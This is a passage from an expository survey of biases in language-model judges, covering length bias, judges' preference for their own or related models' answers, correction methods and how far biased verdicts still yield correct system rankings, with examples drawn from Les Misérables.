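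Twenty-five professionals and researchers from the technology industry judged some of the same material. They also compared answers with baseline answers of similar length that GPT-4 had written for the comparison. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers won under different instructions.

| Instructions | People | GPT-4 as judge | GPT-4, length-controlled | People, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
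| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Detailed answers had a win rate 51 points higher than concise ones when people judged them, and 50 points higher when GPT-4 did. GPT-4 therefore had almost no length bias compared with these readers.

Hu and colleagues conclude that length control is unreliable because it moves the win rates away from the human ones. That comparison is unfair, since length control estimates what the win rates would be if the answers were equally long. Human verdicts on answers of similar length are a better standard, and against them the largest error falls from 24 points to under 10. The method still underrated the detailed, relevant and logical answers.

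Choosing a baseline of similar length worked better, with GPT-4's win rates coming within about a point of the human ones in all three cases. Unlike length alignment, it also leaves the tested system's answer unchanged. But the experimenter has to write baseline answers of several lengths for every question.

The results don't show exactly how much of the preference for longer answers is due to the information in them. Entropy can't measure this, because a false detail about Fantine may raise entropy as much as a true one.

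### When judges penalize length

Some of the evidence on weak or reversed length bias comes from reward models, which score one answer at a time and are mainly used to train chatbots. Hu and colleagues tested ten, and all of them scored GPT-4's detailed answers highest, its ordinary ones next and its concise ones lowest. The effect can be mild. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts and chose the longest for 30.8 per cent of the prompts, against 20 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, so length accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), part of any such correlation reflects real information, and corrections should not try to remove that part.

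Training a model not to favour long answers can make it favour short ones instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to school mathematics problems. Each pair had a wrong answer and a correct one, which was either concise (171 words on average) or wordy (477 words). An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, trained on data selected to remove the preference for wordiness, chose the correct answer less often when it was wordy, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A literary judge trained in this way might penalize an answer for the length added by the quotations that support it.

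A simpler approach is to tell the judge to penalize unnecessary length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends either this or cutting the answers to a fixed length before judging them. Cutting would be a poor choice for literary essays, which often reach their main point at the end.

There is little evidence on whether instructing a judge to ignore length works. On ContextualJudgeBench, OpenAI's o1 did worse than guessing when it was supposed to prefer the more concise of two otherwise equal answers. *Judging the Judges* tested several methods, including a detailed rubric, step-by-step reasoning and order swaps, but none reduced the preference for padding in every judge. None of the methods it describes is just an instruction to ignore length.

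For literary answers, the most practical precaution may be to give both systems the same word limit, with quotations included in the count. The five-sentence limit in the DeepMind study was too loose for this. If both answers must also come close to the word limit, a system that quotes Hugo has less room for its own argument, and a judge's preference for its answer couldn't be due to length.

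## Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. Early studies found strong self-preference but could not fully separate the two explanations. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for comparisons the judge finds difficult, and on average only about a tenth of the measured self-preference remained. Judges varied widely, from those that clearly favour their own answers to those that mark them down. The test closest to literature uses multiple-choice questions about passages that include stories, so it offers only indirect evidence about interpretive essays.

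Suppose a judge compares its own answers about *Les Misérables* with a rival's and chooses its own in 70 of 100 pairs. If literary readers also choose those answers 70 times, the judge has no overall bias towards itself. If they choose them only 50 times, the same 70% win rate includes 20 points that the readers' preferences don't explain.

### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognize it. They took 1,000 news articles with human-written summaries from each of two collections, and had four models summarize the same articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B then each compared their own summaries with those by humans and other models, unlabelled and in both orders. In one task the judge had to pick the summary it had written,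 and in the other the better summary.

All three judges recognized their own summaries more often than chance, and GPT-4 was the most accurate. They were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and they also favoured their own most in that comparison. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognition, and self-preference rose and fell roughly linearly with it. This supports a causal link, although the training could also have changed something else that affects both.

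In a separate experiment, Panickssery and colleagues told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes swapping the names. On one of the two collections, swapping the names reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Hiding the names, as most experimenters do, prevents this effect, but the judge can still go by the writing style.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a different explanation, that judges like familiar text and their own text is familiar. They measured familiarity with perplexity:

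perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i),

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. The lower the perplexity, the more predictable the text. Models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not they had written it themselves.

If this is right, quotations from famous books could have an unearned advantage. Sentences from Hapgood's translation of Hugo will be highly predictable to a model that has memorized it, whoever quotes them, while a line from *The Wild Huntress* would be less familiar. The obscure novels in the controlled test with the bishop's line would help check this. However, later evidence suggests that familiarity is not the main cause of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large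 Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity.

A reader's comment under a forum post about the 2024 study suggests a third cause besides recognition and style. To judge an answer, a model in effect has to answer the question again, and it is more likely to agree with another run of itself than with a different model. If it made a mistake when writing an answer, it is then likely to make the same mistake when judging it.

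### When one answer is known to be right

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks to separate bias from cases where a judge rightly preferred its own answer. A program can check the answers to all three kinds of task. Eleven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

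The models that answered more questions correctly also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three tasks. Most of this preference was deserved. In the mathematics comparisons with exactly one correct answer, Qwen 2.5 72B was right 96.6 per cent of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86 per cent of the time. The researchers call it legitimate self-preference when a model chooses its own correct answer, and harmful self-preference when it chooses its own wrong one.

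Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong when its rival is right. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with a rival's in 100 cases where only one of the two is correct. Its own answer is correct in 95 cases, and it chooses that answer every time. It also chooses its own answer in 4 of the 5 cases (80 per cent) where that answer is wrong. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself (96 per cent) are legitimate.

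On mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the stronger models tended to favour their own wrong answers more often. The model that writes the best answers may therefore be a good judge overall but poor at detecting its own errors.

### Labels from other judges

Most everyday requests have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the reference label. Their measure is

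self-preference = the judge's win rate for its own answers − the reference judges' win rate for the same answers.

In one comparison on AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3 per cent of the time. The reference judges chose Qwen's answers 54.5 per cent of the time, so Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 percentage points. Qwen looks slightly biased towards itself only when compared with Llama, which chose Qwen's answers 50.0 per cent of the time when judging the same pairs.

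Small models were much more biased by this measure. The figure was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, and 2.1 for the version with 14 billion. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models back more of their own mistakes, but the two studies measure different things. Roytburg and colleagues show how they are related:

overall bias = (share of own answers that are worse × rate of choosing them) − (share that are better × rate of not choosing them).

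Suppose a strong judge writes the better answer in 90 per cent of pairs and always recognizes it, but chooses its own answer in 80 per cent of the pairs where the other answer is better. Its overall bias is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percentage points. A weak judge writes the better answer in 30 per cent of pairs, recognizes it 90 per cent of the time, and chooses its own answer in half of the remaining pairs. Its overall bias is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 32 percentage points. The weak judge is less likely to choose its own answer when that answer is worse, but its overall bias is larger because its answer is worse much more often.

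The measure depends on the accuracy of the reference judges' labels. Human annotators agreed with those judges on 74 of 100 sampled pairs from two Llama models. The reference judges gave the larger model a win rate of 66 per cent and the annotators gave it 63, even though they disagreed on 26 pairs. With those win rates, chance alone would produce agreement on about 54 pairs, which makes kappa about 0.43. That is modest for labels meant to reveal small biases, and the reference judges, which are three general-purpose models, might do worse on rival interpretations of a novel.

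### Would the judge have made the same mistake anyway?

Even with perfect labels, how often a judge chooses its own inferior answer is a flawed measure of self-preference. The judge failed to answer these questions well, so it may also be bad at judging any answers to them. A judge that is guessing will choose the worse answer about half the time, whoever wrote it.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a control. On each question, they find a model R whose answer is better than the judge's, and another model K whose answer is also worse than R's. The judge compares its own answer with R's, and then K's answer with R's, each time in both orders. Then

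excess = P(judge chooses its own answer over R's) − P(judge chooses K's answer over R's),

averaged over all such questions. The first term is the rate at which the judge picks its own inferior answer. The second is the rate at which it picks an equally inferior answer by another model, where it has no answer of its own to favour.

In the DeepMind study, for example, Gemini preferred its own answer to GPT-4 Turbo's on the false premise that Fantine and the bishop meet. To test whether authorship also played a part, a researcher could replace Gemini's answer with a similar one from a third model and have Gemini judge again. If Gemini chose the third model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's just as readily, its error about the plot would be enough to explain the original verdict.

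The table shows some of the results. QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about long passages, including stories, and the judge could read the passage. MMLU tests factual knowledge, AlpacaEval contains everyday requests, and XSum contains news articles to summarize. The fourth column is the third column minus the last.

| Judge | Task | Chose its own inferior answer | Chose another model's | Excess, in points |
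|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 32.3% | +6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| GPT-4 | XSum | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

With the control, only one of the three judges on QuALITY, Llama 4 Scout, favours its own answers. The other two chose another model's wrong answer more often than their own. Without the control, all three look about equally biased.

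The excess also varies less with the opponent than the uncorrected rate does. Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer 27.0 per cent of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 52.7 per cent against the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The excess was 6.0 points against DeepSeek-V3 and 8.0 against Llama 3.1 8B.

The negative results are harder to interpret, because two answers can both be worse than R's without being equally bad. A wrong answer from a strong model may be more persuasive than one from a small model, which could explain why the two small judges on QuALITY seem to disfavour their own answers. GPT-4's result on XSum has the same problem. The other summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4 may have chosen them because they were better than its own.

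Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer some reassurance. Across judges and datasets, the judges' win rates correlated strongly (0.85) with those of the models that supplied the other inferior answers. They also repeated the analysis on the checkable tasks using only answers that reached the same wrong result as the judge's, and report consistent findings. For four of the eleven judges, though, the excess changed sign depending on how the researchers chose the answers.

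### What the remaining tenth means

Roytburg and colleagues report that, over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4 per cent of measured self-preference remained after the subtraction. This figure matches a plain average of the proportional changes in 50 of their 54 experiments, leaving out the four on news summaries. A judge with a negative excess counts in that average as a reduction of more than 100 per cent, so it offsets judges that kept much of their bias. Llama 4 Scout kept 18 per cent of its measured self-preference on QuALITY, and Gemma 2 9B kept 53 per cent on AlpacaEval. The excess was zero or negative in 21 of the 54 experiments.

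The uncorrected self-preference rate is therefore a poor guide to which judges are biased, and it would be a mistake to correct any judge's rate by dividing it by ten.

The labels also differ between tasks. QuALITY has an answer key, but for AlpacaEval, Roytburg and colleagues reused the verdicts of the three reference judges from *Beyond the Surface*. These judges agreed with one another fairly well (kappas of 0.60 to 0.68). They agreed more with the majority label (0.77 to 0.84), but each judge's own vote counted towards that label.

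Random errors in the labels should affect both terms of the subtraction about equally, but a preference shared by the three reference judges would not. If all three marked down Gemma's style, they would label some of its good answers as inferior, and Gemma's preference for them would count as bias. Gemma's excess of 22.9 points is therefore less certain than Llama 4 Scout's 6.5, although much larger. Roytburg and colleagues recommend that future studies use human labels for subjective tasks.

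### Answers of equal quality

Another way to remove differences in quality is to compare only answers that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the answers of 20 other models to 100 everyday requests. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

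Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer both times. They subtracted a control rate, which is how often the model chose a particular answer both times when it had written neither.

| Judge | Own answer, both orders | Control rate | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
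| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three showed no clear preference. Models that wrote better answers were not reliably fairer.

The subtraction does not remove a judge's general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it removes these too. They define the control so that each pair of other models' answers enters twice, once with each answer as the one to be chosen. The control rate is therefore half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same winner in both orders, whatever its reasons.

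If a judge always chose the longer answer and always wrote the longest one itself, it would choose its own answer in every pair, and the control rate would be 50 per cent. The method would then give a self-preference score of 50 points, all of it due to length bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score could similarly mean that it prefers a style it doesn't usually write in.

The assumption of equal quality is uncertain too. The scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rank correlation of 0.66. Three experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification into equal and unequal pairs 79.8 per cent of the time, which is good for pairs chosen to be difficult but leaves about one pair in five in doubt.

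### Rubrics and small differences

A rubric breaks a judgement into yes-or-no items, which might leave less room for favouritism. Pombal and colleagues tested this with twelve judges on tasks where a program can check every item, including following instructions such as avoiding commas and solving programming problems. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

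GPT-5's ratio on the programming problems was 20, but 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares error rates that were mostly very low. On the simple instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, though most of these could be due to chance. Among the open models, which the researchers tested in every format, self-preference was significantly stronger in pairwise comparison than with rubrics or single scores. This may be because a judge can recognise its own style more easily when another model's answer is beside it.

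Pombal and colleagues then measured self-preference on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with partly subjective rubrics. They compared each judge's scores with a majority vote of five judges from different model families. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. Judges favoured their own answers more on items about communication than on items about accuracy. On a literary rubric, "explains that the bishop lies to the police" would probably lead to less self-preference than "responds sensitively to the scene".

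### Favouring relatives

A judge can also favour models that resemble it. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B overrated the two larger Gemma 3 models by 8.5 and 5.8 points. But GPT-5 slightly underrated gpt-oss-120b, an open model also from OpenAI.

Preference leakage is a judge's tendency to favour systems related to it, whether they belong to the same model family or were trained on text the judge wrote. Pombal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which judges favoured models trained on data the judges had generated. A team might train a small model on GPT-5's essays about Hugo, then have GPT-5 compare that model's answers with a rival's. The small model's answers may sound like GPT-5's, even though GPT-5 didn't write them.

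Self-preference is hard to rule out because many developers train models on the output of other models and don't always disclose it. *Beyond the Surface* reduced the risk by taking its reference judges from different families than the models it tested. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines the problem directly, using judges that never score their own answers, so any favouritism must come from a family connection or some other similarity. It also records the probability each judge assigns to each answer, to see how far familiarity can explain any favouritism.

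A model might also favour other models' writing over people's. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models compare summaries by people with summaries by models, all about 100 words long. The judges rarely chose the human summary both when it came first and when it came second. For all but the smallest judge, the preference for the model's summary was strongest when it shared the fewest words and phrases with the human one. No human readers compared the summaries, so the models' versions may sometimes have been better. The result is still a reason for caution when a model compares a student's essay with a machine's.

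### What reduces self-preference?

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different family than the models that wrote the answers. A panel of judges can also help. When Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote, the panel was at least as accurate as its individual members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Including accurate judges helped more than including many families.

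A second approach splits the judge's decision into separate criteria. Yang and colleagues asked four strongly biased judges to choose between two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) and took the majority choice as the verdict. Their measure of self-preference fell by 31.5 per cent on average and by 69.9 per cent for LongCat-Flash-Chat. A researcher comparing answers about literature would need to replace some of these criteria, for instance with one on the use of textual evidence.

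Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour their own answers less when they reason before giving a verdict. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that judges chose their own wrong answers less often after long reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit after subtracting the control. When Llama 3.3 70B reasoned first, its excess over the control on MMLU fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but Qwen 2.5 14B's excess on mathematics rose from −2.8 to 18.4.

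Chen, Wang and colleagues disguised the answers by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both in the same style before the judge saw them. With an "attractive" style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B, both in versions without chat training. For literary answers, the rewriting model would have to leave every quotation untouched, and it might still lose what makes an argument distinctive.

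### Pulling judges towards a consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects the ratings after the judge has given its verdicts. Ten models answered 500 difficult questions and judged one another's answers. Compared with the other judges' ratings, GLM-4-Flash overrated its own answers by 90 per cent, while GPT-4o underrated its own by 38 per cent.

The method uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that updates a player's rating after each game:

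new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

Normally K is fixed. UDA uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to soften the verdict, for example by counting a win as 0.8 instead of 1. The network bases both on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the question. Its training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average across all ten judges and needs no human labels.

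On 100 new questions, UDA reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63.4 per cent and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another slightly more, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51.

The average of the ten uncorrected judges correlated at 0.89 with the human ratings, higher than the average for the corrected judges. Anyone who can run ten judges might do better to average them, and UDA seems most useful when only one is available. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, UDA may reinforce it.

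### Changing the judge from the inside

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it runs. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B when it wrongly preferred its own news summaries and when it judged fairly. One of their two methods adds the average difference between these two sets of activations to the model's activations during later judgements. Three other models supplied the reference labels.

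The best versions of the steering reversed 97 per cent of the unjustified votes for the judge's own summaries, while a prompt that reminded the judge about self-preference reversed none. But the steering also reversed between 47 and 93 per cent of the justified votes. If a judge voted for itself 100 times and 30 of those votes were unjustified, the version with the fewest side effects would correct 29 of them but overturn 33 of the 70 justified ones, leaving 34 errors instead of 30. The method reduces votes for the judge's own answers but doesn't reliably spare the justified ones. It also requires access to the model's internal workings, which the makers of closed models don't provide.

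### Measuring it on answers about novels

Roytburg and colleagues' subtraction would suit literary answers if people supplied the labels. Readers would compare the judge's answer and K's answer separately with R's, and the researcher would keep the questions on which R won both times. The judge would then make the same two comparisons.

Such a study would have to be large. If the judge's two verdicts differ on 30 per cent of the questions, the standard error of the excess over n questions is about

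√(0.3 / n).

With 200 usable questions, the 95 per cent interval is about 7.6 points either way, too wide to detect an effect like Llama 4 Scout's. With 800, it is about 3.8 points. If R beats each of the other two answers half the time, independently, only a quarter of the questions are usable. To get 800, the readers would need to make two comparisons for each of 3,200 questions, or 6,400 in all. The literature students in *LitSeg* compared 2,800 pairs. Using several models as K would make more questions usable but add to the readers' work.

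Human labels can't always show whether a judge favours its own answers. Suppose a judge's answer interprets the bishop's silver as a purchase, and a rival's answer interprets it as a gift. The judge prefers its own answer, but most readers on the panel prefer the rival's. The judge may be favouring itself, or it may be consistently applying a defensible minority interpretation, as a human critic would.

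A second control could separate these explanations. The researcher would find or commission an answer in which another model also argues for a purchase from the same evidence. If the judge prefers that answer to the rival's as often as it prefers its own, it is following an interpretation. If it prefers its own more often, and readers consider the two purchase answers equally good, authorship or style is the likelier cause. The remedy depends on the cause, because hiding or rewriting an answer's style would not remove a preference for a shared interpretation.

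Comparisons avoid most of the self-preference problem when the same model writes the answers for both systems, as in the tests of LightRAG. They can show which way of finding passages in a novel works better, but they can't compare how well different models read it.

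## Can biased verdicts still produce a correct ranking?

A ranking built on thousands of verdicts can be right even when many of the verdicts are wrong, as long as the errors don't consistently favour the same system. On questions with an answer key, even a small judge model has put systems in nearly the right order. Where human preference is the standard and the systems are closer in quality, the ranking has depended heavily on which model was the judge.

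### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Suppose systems X and Y answer questions about *Les Misérables*, and X writes the better answer to 60 per cent of them. One judge gets 30 per cent of its verdicts wrong at random, whichever system wrote the better answer. X's expected win rate is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54 per cent. Another judge gets only 20 per cent wrong, but every error favours Y, so X's expected win rate is 0.6 − 0.2, or 40 per cent.

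| Judge | Correct verdicts | X's expected win rate | Chance that X comes first, 100 questions | Chance that X comes first, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 70% | 54% | 76% | 99% |
| Errors favour Y | 80% | 40% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The judge with more correct verdicts produces the wrong ranking, and asking more questions only makes the wrong result more certain.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 judges, each a combination of a model and a scoring method, on answers by 63 systems to 500 general requests, and compared their rankings of the systems with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. Judges that did better on a standard test of single verdicts were not always better at ranking systems. With its best scoring method, the small Llama 3.1 8B reached a Kendall's tau of 0.78, close to the top score of 0.83 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Some judges exaggerated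 the differences between systems. When people preferred the stronger system about 80 per cent of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90 per cent of the time, which makes its win rates misleading but does not change the order.

Errors also distort the ranking more on some pairs than on others. Let θ be the logarithm of a system's strength in the Bradley–Terry model, so that the log-odds of i beating j are θ_i − θ_j. If the difference is 0.1, the better system should win about 52 per cent of the time, so a verdict for the weaker one is unremarkable. At a difference of 3, the better system should win 95 per cent of the time, and a verdict against it is probably a mistake. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that judges' inconsistency occurs mostly on close pairs, where errors affect the ranking little. In their simulation, every judge agreed with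 human verdicts 60 per cent of the time, but judges whose errors fell on pairs with a large difference in strength produced clearly worse rankings.

Brocai and Becker also had six small models compare 200 student essays that argue a position from a source text, a task closer to an essay on Hugo than most chat answers are. Gemma 3 4B chose the same essay in both orders in only 34 per cent of pairs and GPT-5.4 nano in 79 per cent, yet their rankings correlated about equally well with human marks (0.67 and 0.68). The ranking depends largely on pairs of essays that differ greatly in quality. A set of 200 essays contains many such pairs, but a contest between two good systems may contain few.

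### Rankings that match an answer key

The best evidence for pairwise rankings comes from Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*. They took five benchmarks with answer keys and removed the options from the multiple-choice questions, so that systems had to answer in their own words. The judge, a small open model (gpt-oss-20b), saw two answers without the key and chose the one it thought more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these choices and compared the resulting ranking with the systems' actual accuracy. In a separate test, the same judge marked answers right or wrong one at a time, again without the key.

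The table gives Kendall's tau with the accuracy ranking.

| Benchmark | Systems | Comparing pairs | Marking single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 12 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 10 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) | 13 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 11 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

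On the first four benchmarks, the Spearman correlation between the pairwise ranking and accuracy was above 0.9. Although the judge, gpt-oss-20b, could answer only 4.9 per cent of the SimpleQA questions itself, its pairwise comparisons put only about 20 per cent of the pairs of systems in the wrong order. The figure was 38 per cent when it marked answers one at a time.

Comparison also beat marking for two of the other three weak judges on SimpleQA, but the resulting ranking could still be nearly useless. Phi-4's tau was 0.16 when it compared answers and −0.48 when it marked them. Gemma 3 27B was the exception, with 0.24 by comparing and 0.67 by marking. It accepted 91 per cent of all attempted answers, and its few rejections happened to fall mostly on the weakest systems. OpenAI's o3, which knew more of the material and answered 59.3 per cent of the questions correctly, also did better by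 marking, with 0.96 against 0.82 by comparing. If this carries over to literature, comparison is most useful when the judge knows little about the book and can't read it.

The systems differed widely in quality, with accuracy on SimpleQA ranging from 4.4 to 53.8 per cent. Remeli and Hardt had also removed systems within one percentage point of another, which makes ranking easier. Restoring them on GSM8K raised the number of systems from 27 to 41 but lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82, so the filter explains little of the result.

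### Adding style and model family to the Bradley–Terry model

To find out how far known biases affected the rankings, Remeli and Hardt added terms to the model:

log-odds that i beats j = θ_i − θ_j + w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅.

Four of the x terms describe how the two answers differ in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. The fifth records whether an answer comes from the judge's own model family. As in AlpacaEval's length correction, the program fits the weights w to the verdicts, and the corrected ranking leaves out all five terms. For gpt-oss-20b, the correction brought the ranking somewhat closer to the ranking by MMLU-Pro accuracy and changed little elsewhere.

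The result for self-preference is less convincing than the one for style. With a single judge, a system either always belongs to the judge's family or never does. The model can therefore fit the family's wins equally well by assigning its members higher strength or by giving the family term more weight. Verdicts from judges in several families would help distinguish strength from self-preference.

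The formula also shows that a bias towards the weaker of two systems reverses their order only if it is larger than the stronger system's real advantage. Suppose a judge's bias adds 0.4 to Y's log-odds in every comparison with X. If X's real advantage is 0.2, the log-odds for X become −0.2, and X wins 45 per cent of the time instead of 55. If X's real advantage is 2, they become 1.6, and X still wins 83 per cent of the time, down from 88.

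Nearly 60 per cent of the comparisons were between two correct answers or two wrong ones, so correctness could not decide them. Yet a ranking from these pairs alone had an average tau of 0.68. Part of the explanation is what Remeli and Hardt call echo, where some models continue past their final answer by repeating it or inventing another question and answer. In 500 pairs from BIG-Bench Hard where neither answer did this, o3 chose answer A 65 per cent of the time. That fell to 29 per cent when the researchers appended three repetitions of the question and answer to A, and rose to 81 per cent when they appended them to B instead. The repetition had no clear effect when only one of the two answers was correct.

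Echo helped the ranking because less accurate models repeated themselves more. GPT-4o never repeated itself on this benchmark, so essays by strong models will seldom contain this cue. The cues they do contain, such as quotation marks or a confident tone, don't necessarily favour the better system.

### When comparison makes a judge worse

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about pairwise judging. They tested judges on 319 deceptive pairs, in which one answer follows the instructions and the other looks better but doesn't follow them, and on 1,131 human judgments of ordinary chat answers from MT-Bench. The table shows how often the judges agreed with the human labels.

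| Judge | Deceptive pairs, separate scores | Deceptive pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, separate scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparing answers directly, rather than scoring each one separately, made these judges easier to deceive but more accurate on ordinary answers. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which did better with separate scores on both deceptive and ordinary answers. The chat answers that Tripathi and colleagues rewrote also swayed judges more in direct comparisons. The harm was smallest for GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the table.

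In 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts that Jeong and colleagues examined, the judge's explanation correctly described the flaws in the answer it went on to choose. Their remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing the two. On the deceptive pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36.1 to 54.2 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0 to 78.1, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9 to 86.2. On ordinary pairs, it made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy.

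PRePair could suit whole novels, because the judge would read the book only once for each answer and could then make every comparison from its analyses. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Scoring answers separately can also be enough to rank systems. Gera and colleagues found that judges ranked systems better this way than by comparing each answer with a fixed baseline answer, although GPT-4o was an exception.

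### Close systems and questions without a key

The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible. Jeong and colleagues counted wrong verdicts on answers chosen to fool a judge, while Remeli and Hardt ranked systems of widely different accuracy on whatever answers those systems gave. A judge that is easy to fool can still rank such systems correctly if few of their answers fool it.

The reversal of LightRAG's lead over ordinary retrieval fits the same explanation. One model wrote the answers for both systems, so they probably differed so little in quality that order and length outweighed the difference. *The Progress Illusion*, by Xu, Gaur and colleagues, reports that judges correlate weakly with human judgments whenever the systems perform similarly.

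It also matters whether the question has a correct answer. When one answer was right and the other wrong, o3 largely ignored the repetition. A judge comparing two defensible readings of the bishop's gift has no correct answer to rely on. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, the rank correlation between judges and people was typically 0.35 or less, and changing the judge often reordered the models.

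Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five recent models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests between nine systems, with the answers shown in both orders. They compared the results with human votes on the same contests. In 23 pairs of systems, one system won at least 60 per cent of the votes. The last column counts those pairs for which the judge did not reliably reproduce that result, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts).

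| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with the human ranking | Unsettled pairs, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 16 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 3 |

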